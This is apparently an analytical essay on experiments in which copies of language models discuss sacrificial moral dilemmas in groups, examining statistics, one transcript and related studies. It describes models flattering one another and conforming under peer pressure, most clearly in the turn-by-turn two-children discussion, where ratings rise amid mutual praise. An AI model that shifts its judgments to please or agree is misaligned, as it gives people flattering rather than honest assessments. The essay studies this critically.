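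| Share of ratings at or above | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone (invented) | 85% | 60% | 35% | 20% | 8% | 2% | 3.1 |
| After a shift of 0.635 | 91% | 74% | 50% | 32% | 14% | 4% | 3.7 |
| After a shift of 1.65 | 97% | 89% | 74% | 57% | 31% | 10% | 4.6 |

With the pooled shift, the average rises by more than half a point but stays on the unacceptable side. A shift as large as Gemma3's moves it to the acceptable side. Whether a deployed group of models would recommend the sacrifice therefore depends on the model's starting point as well as the size of the shift.

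The groups became more accepting of the sacrifice, which is more surprising because the models had leaned against it on average. Discussion often makes people more extreme in the direction they already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. That effect would have made most of the groups more opposed to the sacrifice.

### Did the discussion cause it?

Only the group copies were told to seek consensus and invited to revise their opinions, so the prompts could account for some of the boost. Even the final "private" request repeated that the goal of the discussion had been a consensus. It also called for the score that matched the copy's "current opinion", which implies that opinions can change.

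Seeking consensus can't by itself explain a higher average. If three copies would have given 2, 2 and 5 alone and they settle on 3, the average is still 3. But two of the three ratings have gone up, so this regression, which uses the whole distribution, can be affected by compromise even when the average doesn't change. In the experiment, the average ratings in personal dilemmas also rose, so compromise can't be the full explanation.

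The invitation to revise is harder to rule out as a cause of the boost. A copy that starts at 2 can go down by one point or up by five. If repeated revision adds some random movement, ratings near the bottom will tend to drift towards the middle, which will look like a utilitarian boost even if arguments about the greater good had no effect. This would also explain why impersonal dilemmas showed no boost, if the models rated those closer to 4 to begin with, as people's greater approval of impersonal harm would suggest.

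Drift towards the middle could account for part of the boost, but it explains the differences between models poorly. It predicts that the models with the lowest solo ratings should move the most, and they didn't. GPT-4.1 had the lowest average solo rating and the smallest shift. Gemma3 had the largest shift by far, even though it was more accepting alone than every model except QwQ.

Wording is another possible cause, because small changes in a prompt can change a model's moral verdicts considerably. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) re-examined a finding by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl that o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. On the trolley problem, the gap came from how the question was worded. GPT-4o often refused to answer when the user asked for advice ("Should I...?"), but when Himmelreich asked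 whether the act was morally permissible, all four models in the study converged on the utilitarian answer. On the footbridge case, the reasoning models tended to be more utilitarian across different wordings, though they often refused or gave a non-utilitarian answer.

That problem is only a small concern for the group experiment, because both conditions used the language of acceptability and refusals were rare. The more general warning still applies. The experiment used only one wording for the solo prompt and one for the group prompt, so it is unclear how much of the shift would remain if either were reworded.

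The existing transcripts could show, without new runs, how much of the boost comes from the group instructions and how much arises during discussion. The first copy to speak in a group has seen the group instructions but none of the other copies' arguments. If its opening rating is already higher than a solo rating, the instructions account for that difference. Any further rise between its opening and final ratings happened during the discussion. This analysis would not show whether a copy moves because of what the others write or because it has gone over the dilemma several times. Keshmirian and colleagues examined the second possibility by having one model repeatedly criticise and revise its own reasoning.

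### How certain the numbers are

The analysis overstates how certain the shift in personal dilemmas is, because it treats the ratings as more independent than they are. It puts the shift at more than 14 times its standard error, when about twice is normally enough to call a result significant.

Copies that have spent six rounds working towards a consensus will tend to give similar final ratings. If three copies always agreed perfectly, their three ratings would contain no more information than one. The regression allows for differences between dilemmas and between repetitions of a dilemma, but has no term for ratings that come from the same discussion.

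At worst, if all three ratings in a group were always identical, the true standard error could be roughly √3, or about 1.73, times the reported one. GPT-4.1's shift is 3.35 times its reported standard error, and dividing by 1.73 gives 1.9, just below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The next weakest result, for Llama3.3, falls from 5.1 to 2.9, which is still above the threshold. So the overlap between ratings in a discussion could undermine the evidence for a boost in GPT-4.1, which showed no boost in pairs, but the boost in the other five models would remain statistically significant.

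A more serious problem is that the regression uses one boost for all dilemmas. Discussion might make copies far more accepting of some sacrifices and less accepting of others, in which case the average depends on which 32 dilemmas the researchers used. Running the same dilemmas more times would not fix this. Suppose the boost varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. The standard error of the average would then be at least 1/√32, or 0.18, instead of the reported 0.044. A shift of 0.635 would still be a clear result, but it would be about three and a half times its standard error instead of 14 times.

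The fit improved substantially when the researchers allowed ratings of a dilemma to drift as the repetition number went up. This is odd, because a copy carries nothing over from one run to the next, so the tenth presentation should be just like the first. The cause may be mundane, such as the order in which the data files were combined, but it is worth checking before anyone relies on the exact size of the boost.

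### Next to the human experiments

The model paper's title deliberately echoes that of the human paper. The two studies' designs have a lot in common but differ at almost every step.

| | People in Munich, first experiment | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Group members | Four or five different people | Two or three copies of one model |
| Stories | Half sacrificial dilemmas, half everyday rule-breaking | Personal and impersonal sacrificial dilemmas |
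| Task when alone | Give a rating | Write an argument, then give a rating |
| Discussion | Three minutes, face to face | Six rounds of written turns |
| Solo baseline | The same people, before the discussion | Separate runs of the same model |
| Rating that shows the boost | The one the group agreed on | Each copy's private rating afterwards |

The last row matters most because the models' boost appears in the private ratings after the discussion, where the human boost that Keshmirian and colleagues found in Munich vanished. A like-for-like comparison would therefore show a rise in the models and no change in people.

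When the copies gave their "private" ratings, they still had the transcript of the discussion in their prompts, while the people in Munich had only a hazy memory of theirs. The results therefore don't show that the models were truly persuaded and the people were not. Without the transcript, a copy would return to its solo ratings, because nothing else about it has changed. Neither version of the test matches what happened to the people.

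The two effects are similar in size, probably by coincidence. In Munich, group discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.4, and the models' overall shift of 0.31 corresponds to almost exactly the same factor. The human figure averages over stories in which nobody dies, while the model figure averages over personal dilemmas, which showed a clear shift, and impersonal ones, which showed none.

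Members of a human group have different views and experiences, so one of them may know something that the others don't. Copies of one model have the same training, so each could have written most of what it reads from the others. The copies can still raise different considerations, but pooled knowledge probably doesn't explain the boost.

The order of the conditions could have affected the ratings in Munich, but it can't affect the models' ratings, because a fresh copy of a model has no practice and doesn't get tired. Researchers can also run the same dilemma as many times as they like with judges that are identical at the start, which is impossible with people.

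### Newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have directly replicated the solo-versus-group comparison with newer models. Two related experiments record each model's view before the discussion begins, which the NeurIPS design did not do separately.

In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues had five different models debate 1,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. The models included Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4.1. Each model first voted privately on which group of road users should die. If the vote wasn't unanimous, the models argued for up to five rounds. They ended up unanimous in 94.7% of the dilemmas.

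The groups' decisions were more extreme than the initial votes. The researchers measured how much each feature of a dilemma, such as the number of lives on each side, changed the probability of a choice, and compared this with the feature's effect on people who had faced similar dilemmas online. For the number of lives, the gap between models and people grew from 6.4 percentage points before the debate to 25.8 after it. Todorov and colleagues attribute such gaps to groups settling on simple rules and going further than people's more moderate preferences.

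A plain majority vote can also produce this pattern, even without a utilitarian boost. If five models each independently choose to save the larger group 70% of the time, a majority of them will do so 84% of the time, without any model changing its answer. In these debates, the models in the minority mostly switched to the majority's side, which has much the same effect. This effect cannot explain the boost in personal dilemmas, because the models mostly started out against the sacrifice in those cases.

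In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) studied how models revise moral judgments under pressure, including newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max. They used 78 dilemmas with a 7-point scale from strong preference for one option to strong preference for the other. In one experiment, a copy of a model first gave its own judgment. Three more copies then argued for positions the researchers had assigned, and the first copy judged again. The more capable models generally held out when two of the three copies opposed them, but gave way when all three did.

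In another experiment, Wang and Koch gave models a single argument for a position at a chosen distance from their own. When the position was one or two points away, the models' average rating moved 30% to 50% of the way towards it. When it was four or more points away, the average moved 7% to 24% of the way. So a copy that starts at 2 would move by about 0.6 to 1 point after reading an argument for 4, and by about 0.3 to 1 point after reading an argument for 6.

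Copies of the same model usually start with similar views, within the range where they influence one another most easily. Over six rounds, a series of modest steps could therefore move them further than one bold argument would. This plausibly explains how a shift can build up within a group, but not why it moves towards accepting the sacrifice, since neither end of Wang and Koch's scale was utilitarian and their copies argued for positions the researchers had assigned.

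## What the models say: one discussion followed turn by turn

When copies of a model become more accepting of a sacrifice during a discussion, the arguments they write may offer some clues about why, which their ratings can't show. Keshmirian and colleagues published one discussion in full, between two copies of an unnamed model labeled Agent 1 and Agent 2.

In the dilemma, a parent and two children, aged eight and five, live under enemy occupation. A doctor at the enemy's headquarters performs painful experiments that always kill. He gives the parent 24 hours to bring him one of the children, and the parent may choose which. If the parent refuses, the doctor will find both children and experiment on them.

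Refusing saves nobody, because whichever child the parent hands over would have died anyway, whereas the stranger in the footbridge case is safe unless somebody pushes him. The argument for the sacrifice is therefore about as strong here as it can be in a sacrificial dilemma.

### From 2 to 6 in twelve turns

Agent 1's opening statement already contains most of the discussion's arguments. Choosing a child would make the parent complicit and leave them with terrible guilt. Refusing would doom both children, so choosing one might save the other. The parent is also acting under duress, from a desperate wish to save a child. Agent 1 then rates the decision 2 out of 7.

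| Turn | Agent | Rating | New consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Complicity and guilt; saving one child; coercion; the parent's motive |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Lasting trauma for the parent and surviving child; a call for empathy instead of strict judgment |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | None |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | "Moral resilience" |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | Growth after trauma, in passing |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | None |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | None |
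| 8 | 2 | 6 | Personal growth, now as a separate argument |
| 9 | 1 | 6 | None |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | "Collective" growth |
| 11 | 1 | 6 | None |
| 12 | 2 | 6 | None |
| Private | 1 | 7 | None |
| Private | 2 | 6 | None |

In the early turns, each copy of the model moves past the other's rating. Agent 1 goes from 2 to 4 in response to Agent 2's 3, and Agent 2 then goes from 3 to 5 in response to the 4. This doesn't look like a compromise, since two judges who start at 2 and 3 and want to agree could settle on either number. In Wang and Koch's experiments, by contrast, models on average moved at most halfway towards an argument one or two points away.

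By turn 5 both copies give a rating of 5, so they have reached the consensus they were told to seek. But the program always runs for six rounds, and the instructions still require a detailed response each time. The copies spend two turns restating their agreement. Then Agent 2 brings up personal growth and suggests that the ratings "might still underestimate the complexity of the situation". It moves to 6, and Agent 1 follows. If the program had stopped when the copies agreed, the discussion would have ended at 5. It would be easy to check whether ratings generally keep rising after agreement. If they do, the fixed number of rounds partly explains the boost.

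Complexity is also an odd reason for a higher rating. If a case is hard to judge, that is a reason to be less sure of any answer, including Agent 1's private 7, which means "completely acceptable".

All eleven turns after the first contain the words "I appreciate", followed by the other agent's name and a compliment on its thinking. Turns 10 and 12 are almost identical. Agent 1 raises its rating by five points, counting from its private rating, and the only new idea it adds is the passing mention of growth. With its other increases, it praises and summarizes what Agent 2 has written. Agent 2 raises its rating by three points and offers something new each time, though "moral resilience" is more of a label than an argument.

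No agent argues for a lower rating. In turn 2, Agent 2 raises trauma, the only new consideration that might have counted against the choice. By turn 4, Agent 2 describes that trauma as something people can heal from, and after that it serves as evidence of the parent's strength.

### Saving a child or excusing a parent

Lawyers and philosophers distinguish between a justification, which shows that an act was permissible, and an excuse, which shows that the person doesn't deserve blame even if the act was wrong. Saving a child who would otherwise die is a justification for choosing. Coercion is usually an excuse, because we don't blame people much for what they do when someone threatens their children.

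The copies were supposed to rate how acceptable the parent's decision was, but Agent 2 writes in turn 2 that we should view any decision in such a situation with empathy, and from then on the ratings increasingly measure sympathy for the parent. That would explain why Agent 1 writes that the choice "violates fundamental human rights" when it gives a 4 and again when it gives a 6, since the objection would no longer affect the rating.

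The welfare argument, that one child lives instead of none, appears in the opening statement, which ends in a 2. Later turns add almost nothing to it. They repeatedly mention the parent's "intention to minimize harm", but that concerns the parent's motive rather than the number of survivors. Growth after trauma is a welfare argument of sorts, though a weak one. It implies that the survivors' lives may go better than feared, but it mainly offsets the worry about trauma that Agent 2 itself had raised.

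Neither copy mentions the best argument for choosing, which is that the child who is handed over would have died anyway. Nor does either mention what it would be like for that child to be handed over by a parent. They discuss the psychological effects only on the two survivors.

So new reasons about welfare seem to explain very little of the rise. We can't rule out from the text that a copy came to give more weight to the argument it started with, as people sometimes do after hearing a point repeated. But the discussion looks more like the general leniency that Germar found in human groups than like a growing concern for outcomes.

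One discussion out of thousands is weak grounds for generalising, and this one's rise of four points is far larger than the average boost, which was probably around half a point. The dilemma is also unusual because a villain forces the choice. In the footbridge case, nobody forces the bystander to push the stranger, so copies discussing it can't appeal to coercion. If something in this discussion also drives the boost elsewhere, it is more likely to be sympathy for a person in an awful position, along with the habit of agreeing and adding a little more.

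The opening rating was 2, lower than the average that any of the six models gave to personal dilemmas when working alone (the lowest was 2.66). So in this discussion, the group instructions don't seem to have raised the rating before the models exchanged any messages.

### The wording of all the arguments

Keshmirian and colleagues also used automated tools to analyze all the arguments. Earlier studies of people had linked deontological judgments to talk of harm, emotional language and concrete wording, so the researchers checked whether these features were also linked to the models' ratings.

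To measure harm framing, the researchers used MoralBERT, a program that estimates how likely a text is to frame an issue in terms of harm. Arguments with more harm framing came with lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.19 for solo arguments and −0.16 for both pairs and groups of three. The researchers suggest that such arguments dwell on the person who would be sacrificed. Alternatively, gruesome dilemmas may lead to both more talk of harm and lower ratings, without either affecting the other.

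Either way, the relation between harm framing and ratings is too weak to explain the boost. In the previous section's invented ratings, the boost raised the average by about 0.55 points, or 0.36 standard deviations. If harm framing lowered ratings by as much as a correlation of −0.16 implies, groups would have to use over two standard deviations less of it than solo copies to produce that boost. Almost every group argument would then fall below the solo average for harm framing, but MoralBERT's estimates ran from 0 to almost 100% in every condition.

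Concreteness is even less related to the ratings. The team scored each argument with a dictionary that rates words from 1 (abstract, like "freedom") to 5 (concrete, like "rock"). The correlations with ratings were 0.08 for solo arguments, −0.03 for pairs and −0.04 for groups of three. The models wrote abstractly about killing both alone and in groups. All their arguments scored between about 2.0 and 2.6, and with so little variation, any correlation would be hard to detect.

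Emotional tone changed much more. Two classifiers assigned each argument the emotion it most strongly expressed:

| Classifier | Emotion | Solo | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six basic emotions | Disgust | 39% | 19% |
| | Fear | 20% | 24% |
| | Neutral | 37% | 51% |
| Twenty-seven emotions | Approval | 12% | 33% |
| | Disapproval | 4% | 1% |
| | Neutral | 82% | 62% |

The two classifiers give different figures for how neutral the solo arguments were, so the absolute levels mean little, but both show negative emotion falling. In their conference poster, Keshmirian and colleagues describe a shift from disgust to fear. But fear rose by only four points, so most of the fall in disgust seems to have been matched by a rise in neutral.

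Less disgust at the sacrifice would fit the idea that breaking a rule feels less bad in a group. But a classifier that labels a text "approval" doesn't identify what the text approves of. In the two-children discussion, every turn after the first praises the other copy, which may be enough to explain why approval nearly triples. Disgust may fall because a discussion turn, unlike a solo argument, is partly about the discussion, which gives less cause for disgust than the dilemma does. Comparing only the private arguments would largely solve this problem, because a copy writing in private has no other copy to praise.

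In the last analysis, most of the language features that make a speaker seem receptive, such as hedges and positive emotion, were rarer in discussions than in solo arguments. This surprised the researchers, who had expected copies that were changing their minds to sound more open to opposing views. Some features that make a speaker seem less receptive, such as negations and words that signal reasoning, were rarer too. Keshmirian and colleagues call this a more impoverished discourse. The first thing to check is whether the discussion texts were shorter, which would lower both counts unless they were measured per word. If the result holds up, the copies offered fewer explicit reasons while their ratings moved, which is also how the two-children discussion reads after turn 4.

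### People read the arguments

The team also checked whether a model's rating matched the argument that came with it. They recruited 112 people in the United States to read about 1% of the arguments, drawn from different models, dilemma types and conditions. Two people read each argument. Each person read four and rated, from 1 to 7, how much each one supported a utilitarian approach and, separately, a deontological one.

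Across 134 arguments about dilemmas with a clear utilitarian option, the rating a model gave at the end of its argument correlated at 0.58 with the readers' average utilitarian rating. So when a model gave a higher rating, readers tended to find its argument more utilitarian. The match is far from perfect, but only two readers rated each argument, and their disagreements would lower the correlation even if the models' ratings fitted the arguments exactly.

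The breakdown by type adds little. The correlation was 0.53 for 42 arguments about personal dilemmas and 0.70 for 29 about impersonal ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. It was −0.39 for statements about instrumental harm, but this is based on only six arguments, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.91 to 0.61.

The check gives weaker support to the claim that the models reasoned in a utilitarian way. Readers who see an argument conclude that the parent may hand over a child will probably rate it as supporting a utilitarian approach, because that is the utilitarian answer, even if the argument relies on coercion and moral resilience. Readers could tell the difference if they had to say which reasons the argument relied on. A correlation across all the arguments also doesn't establish that group arguments are more utilitarian than solo ones. The researchers would need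 to compare the readers' average ratings between conditions, ideally including the deontological ratings, which could show whether the groups' arguments appeal less to rules or more to outcomes.

### How people justify their judgments

The reasons people give for their moral judgments vary with the kind of violation. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Morality*, Wheeler and Laham (2016) asked participants to justify their judgments of a series of moral violations in a way that would persuade someone else to agree. Participants chose justifications from a list in one study and wrote their own in the other. According to Wheeler's summary for other psychologists, they tended to cite outcomes when the violation involved harm or unfairness, such as bullying. They appealed more to emotion for disloyalty and disrespect for authority. They commonly appealed to rules for violations of purity,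 such as unconventional sexual practices, and also cited rules for harm.

Sacrificial dilemmas are about harm, so people who have to persuade others will probably talk about outcomes whatever they privately think. This fits the Munich result, where ratings rose when people were with others and fell back in private. Talk about outcomes is also weak evidence of utilitarian thinking, because people can cite outcomes to explain why something is wrong, as Wheeler and Laham's participants did. For example, the obvious reason not to push the stranger is that he will die.

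People also follow principles that they don't mention. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, studied three principles that guide judgments of harm:

- Causing harm by acting is worse than causing it by failing to act.
- Harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect.
- Harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it.

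When people explained their judgments, they generally cited the first and third principles, but not the second. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, found a similar gap for the principle of double effect in a large online sample. This principle permits some harms as side effects but not as means to an end.

A transcript of people discussing the footbridge case would therefore leave out some of what influences their judgments. Even if nobody mentions that pushing the man uses him as a means, it may still affect every participant's rating. The same caution applies to model transcripts, although experiments are needed to answer the separate question of whether a model's stated reasons produce its verdicts.

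Nobody appears to have published coded transcripts of people discussing sacrificial dilemmas in groups, which would be the most useful comparison. Existing studies compare the reasons given by individual people with those given by individual models.

### People and models on one coding scheme

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), people and models judged the same 500 short moral scenarios and picked their reasons from the same lists. Three people judged each scenario. The strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the human majority's verdict about 88% to 89% of the time, but their reasons overlapped much less with the ones people picked.

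In one example about a duty and an excuse, someone asks whether you are supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and you answer that you aren't, because you stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three people marked it as irrelevant, since they were judging whether the theft affected the duty to pay, but every model responded to the theft itself and marked the excuse as morally wrong. The same difference appeared across items about duties and excuses, where people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%) and the strongest models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%).

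Where judges could pick several moral principles, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both judges picked by the number that at least one of them picked. If one judge picks harm and honesty and the other picks harm and respect, they share one of three principles, so the overlap is 0.33. For fields with a single choice, the figures below are the share of cases in which two judges agreed.

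| Reasons for the verdict | Two people | Two of the strongest models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Status of an excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Reason in justice cases | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

The first column matters as much as the low figures in the last column, which Machidon and colleagues stress, because two people don't share many principles either. In the everyday cases, a person and a model overlap 83% as much as two people do, and in the cases about duties 89% as much. The last column also includes weaker open models, which may lower its figures. So the evidence that a model gives different reasons from a person is weaker than it looks from the figure of 0.235. The models do stand out for how much they resemble one another, even though three different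 companies built them.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found something similar with free text. They took 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and used a classifier to sort the values in the replies into 60 types. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and for the ten models, which included GPT-4o-mini and o1. But the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions of values, and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

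The contrast is partly between a crowd of commenters and a handful of models, and any one commenter might be as repetitive as a model. The gap was also smaller within individual dilemmas, where people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46 on a measure of diversity that runs from 0 (only one value) to 1 (all values equally common). The crowd is still the right comparison for group discussions, because people in a group differ, while copies of a model share the same short list of values. This would help to explain why seven turns about two doomed children produced hardly any new ideas.

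*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. In an existing benchmark, philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and models' free-form answers covered a disappointing share of them. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write such lists themselves. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. The same models' free-form answers had scored 68% to 72%. A model that leaves out a consideration may therefore be able to produce it when asked. If someone had asked either copy for the best argument for handing over a child, it might well have replied that the child would die anyway.

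Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that appeared on only one side, using lists by eleven models:

| Subject of the point | Only in the philosophers' lists | Only in the models' lists |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Limits of one's knowledge | 285 | 829 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Duties of a role | 176 | 173 |

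The philosophers and the models raised nearly the same number of unshared points about consequences, but the models raised more than twice as many unshared points overall. Consequences therefore make up 36% of the 2,542 points that only the philosophers raised, but 15% of the 5,748 that only the models raised. Almost half of the models' extra points are about practical wisdom and framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. Another model assigned these labels, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the two-children discussion shows the same pattern, with a great deal about nuance and context and very little about what would happen to whom.

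### The same words in different arguments

These studies mostly measure vocabulary in a broad sense, meaning which values, principles or considerations come up. Two arguments can share all of those and still differ in structure, because a consideration can support either side. In the two-children discussion, harm supports the choice because the parent intends to minimise it. Across all the arguments, those framed around harm tended to get lower ratings, but a count of harm words can't distinguish the two uses.

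*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) sorts the reasons models give in trolley problems by moral theory. It identifies 16 kinds of reason in about 100 model responses and assigns each to consequentialism or deontology. This works well for reasons such as the number of lives saved. Coercion is harder to place, because someone who cites it is excusing the act, not claiming that the outcome was good or that the act followed a rule. A scheme built only from models' answers may also miss reasons that people give and models don't.

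A scheme for group discussions would also need to record which option each reason favours, whether it concerns the act or the person who performs it, whether anyone has raised it before, and how the ratings change afterwards. Researchers could apply it to model transcripts and to recordings of people discussing the same dilemmas. If human groups become more accepting because they care more about outcomes, as Rokosz and colleagues' results suggest, their ratings should tend to rise after someone mentions what will happen to the people involved. In the models' two-children discussion, the ratings rise after remarks about the parent's character.

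## Consequences, rules or impartiality: what shifts in model groups

Besides reading transcripts, researchers can look for the cause of a shift by varying the questions and seeing which answers change. Keshmirian and colleagues did this by giving their six models four more sets of questions. They concluded that groups of models become more accepting of a sacrifice for different reasons than groups of people do, and that the reasons differ from model to model.

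### Where single models start

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to 15 models from 2023 and 2024. They presented each of the nine statements to every model ten times under each of six sets of instructions. Some sets reversed the answer options so that any bias toward a particular number or position would average out.

Ten of the 15 models scored significantly higher on impartial beneficence than the 282 people who had taken the scale in an earlier study, and nine scored significantly lower on instrumental harm. Marraffini and colleagues discarded five of the 30 averages because the model's answers were too inconsistent. No major moral theory combines these two attitudes so strongly, and the team called the result an "artificial moral criteria".

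The average hides a difference between models, though:

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

The strongest models of the time were no more impartial than people, and two were less impartial. High impartial beneficence appeared mostly in smaller models, while rejection of instrumental harm was more widespread.

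Newer models lean the same way. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) tested six models released in 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. They used 90 extra statements that Marraffini and colleagues had written with GPT-4's help, after replacing two duplicates. Another of their tests casts doubt on what the instrumental harm score measures.

One of the statements, paraphrased, is that causing people extreme pain in an experiment is morally correct if it guarantees a painkiller for millions. Erisken and colleagues reversed the statement, so that it was morally correct to let the millions go on suffering rather than run the experiment. They also reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "strongly agree" and 7 meant "strongly disagree". A model with a settled view should get about the same score on both versions. But a model that disagrees with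 any sentence describing something awful will pick "disagree" both times, scoring 2 on the first version and 6 on the second.

Most models' scores on instrumental harm shifted a lot, and some crossed the neutral point. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, with steady answers about harm but unsteady ones about impartial beneficence. Reversing the answer options, as Marraffini and colleagues did, can't reveal these shifts because the statement stays the same.

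Some of the inverted statements aren't true opposites of the originals, so part of the shift may be consistent. In one survival scenario, the original statement is that you have a duty to share your food equally with a stranger, and the inversion is that you have a duty to put your own supply first. Someone who thinks either choice is permissible should reject both. Even so, a low score for instrumental harm probably reflects some reluctance to endorse unpleasant sentences as well as a view about harm. If a group's score rises, the group may have become less reluctant to endorse such sentences without changing its view about harm.

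The reasons models give also depend on whether they have already answered. According to *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, models tend to appeal to duties when they reason before answering, and appeal more to consequences when they explain an answer afterwards. Copies in a discussion both reason towards an answer and, from their second turn onwards, defend a rating they have already given. Appeals to consequences could therefore become more common during a discussion without causing any copy to change its rating.

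### More tolerant of harm or more impartial?

Keshmirian and colleagues used the Oxford scale to test whether groups become more impartial or more tolerant of harm. Single copies of a model rated their agreement with each statement, while groups discussed it and tried to reach a consensus.

The preprint of the NeurIPS paper has a table of the shifts in log-odds from solo to group. The percentages below show what each shift would do to a share of ratings that started at 50%.

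| Model | Impartial beneficence | 50% becomes | Instrumental harm | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 | −0.27 (not significant) | 43% | 3.35 | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.15 | 24% | 1.67 | 84% |
| Llama3.3 | −5.36 | 0.5% | 1.63 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.23 (not significant) | 44% | 1.43 | 81% |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 (not significant) | 53% | −0.43 (not significant) | 40% |
| QwQ | −0.77 | 32% | 2.61 | 93% |

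Taken at face value, this kind of shift is worrying. Acceptance of instrumental harm rose in five of the six models, while impartial beneficence rose significantly in none and fell in three. Llama3.3's agreement with statements about impartial concern nearly collapsed.

The preprint's text contradicts its table. Keshmirian and colleagues wrote that impartial beneficence rose significantly when they pooled the models, and their abstract lists "enhanced impartiality" among the ways model groups differ from human groups. But the six shifts in the table average −1.28, so pooling the models should give a fall unless some models contributed far more ratings than others.

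The most likely explanation is that some of the signs are reversed. A shift can be calculated as group minus solo or solo minus group, and the preprint doesn't seem to use one convention throughout. In its results for another set of dilemmas, it reports both a shift of 0.427 for GPT-4.1 and a shift of −0.363 for QwQ as the model becoming more accepting of a beneficial act.

If all the signs in the Oxford table are reversed, groups became more impartial in three models and less tolerant of harm in five. If only the signs in the impartial beneficence columns are reversed, groups became more impartial and more tolerant of harm. The same numbers therefore support three different conclusions.

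The published abstract still lists enhanced impartiality, now as one example among "diverse profiles". The conference poster describes GPT-4.1 as becoming "more outcome-focused and beneficence-oriented in groups", the opposite of the −1.15 in the preprint. Both are consistent with a reversed sign. But on the poster, Keshmirian and colleagues also describe Qwen2.5 as largely unaffected by discussion outside personal dilemmas, while the preprint reports a highly significant shift in its tolerance of harm, whichever direction that went. Neither the poster nor the abstract gives the estimates behind these descriptions. I wouldn't base any claim about impartiality on the Oxford results until someone checks the signs and reruns the analysis.

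Even with the signs settled, the scale has only four statements about harm and five about impartial concern. If the spread between items is the same as assumed earlier for the personal dilemmas, the average shift over four statements would have a standard error of at least 0.5. Gemma3's shift in instrumental harm would still be much larger than that error, but Qwen2.5's would be just under three standard errors.

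Erisken and colleagues offer some independent evidence. They put six copies of a model in a shared chat for four rounds and asked each for one sentence of reasoning and a score. Copies answering alone got the same prompt as the groups, including the line about being part of a group of agents. This avoids a weakness of the NeurIPS experiment, where only the group copies were told to seek consensus and invited to revise.

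Most models scored differently in groups than alone, and one reported pattern is a move towards the ends of the scale. A model that starts out against instrumental harm and in favour of impartial beneficence would then become less tolerant of harm and more impartial. The Oxford table would show this pattern if all its signs were reversed. This is only a hint, because the table covers different models and the groups' scores were also sensitive to inverting the statements.

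Erisken and colleagues also had a language model classify the reasons that copies gave. In groups of Claude 3.5 Haiku, 62.8% of the relevant responses appealed to peer pressure, meaning roughly that the others had converged on an answer. The figure was 42.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, 24.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. These stated reasons may not be what actually caused the responses. But a copy that changes its judgment because the others changed theirs needn't have become more sensitive to consequences, less sensitive to norms or more impartial. Tests that look only for those three changes will misclassify conformity as one of them.

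### Historical decisions and failures to act

Psychologists have also written dilemmas based on real historical events. Keshmirian and colleagues used some where the choice was to kill one person to save many, and others where the sacrifice was something less than a life, such as resources. Groups were more accepting of both. The overall shift was 2.12 in log-odds, which would turn 50% into 89%. (The preprint gives a standard error of 0.29 and a z-value of 9.23, which don't fit together, but the result is clear with either.)

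That is over three times the shift in personal dilemmas, which counts against the explanation that groups of copies just became less averse to killing with their own hands. If they had, ratings should not have changed in cases where nobody dies. Yet ratings did not change in the impersonal dilemmas, where somebody does die. Something else about the historical cases must matter, perhaps their wording or how acceptable the decisions seemed to begin with.

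Another set of dilemmas separated harm caused by acting, such as flipping a switch, from harm caused by failing to act, such as not diverting a train. If discussion makes copies of a model more willing to intervene regardless of the outcome, their ratings should rise for harmful acts and fall for harmful omissions.

| Model | Harm by acting | Harm by omission |
|---|---|---|
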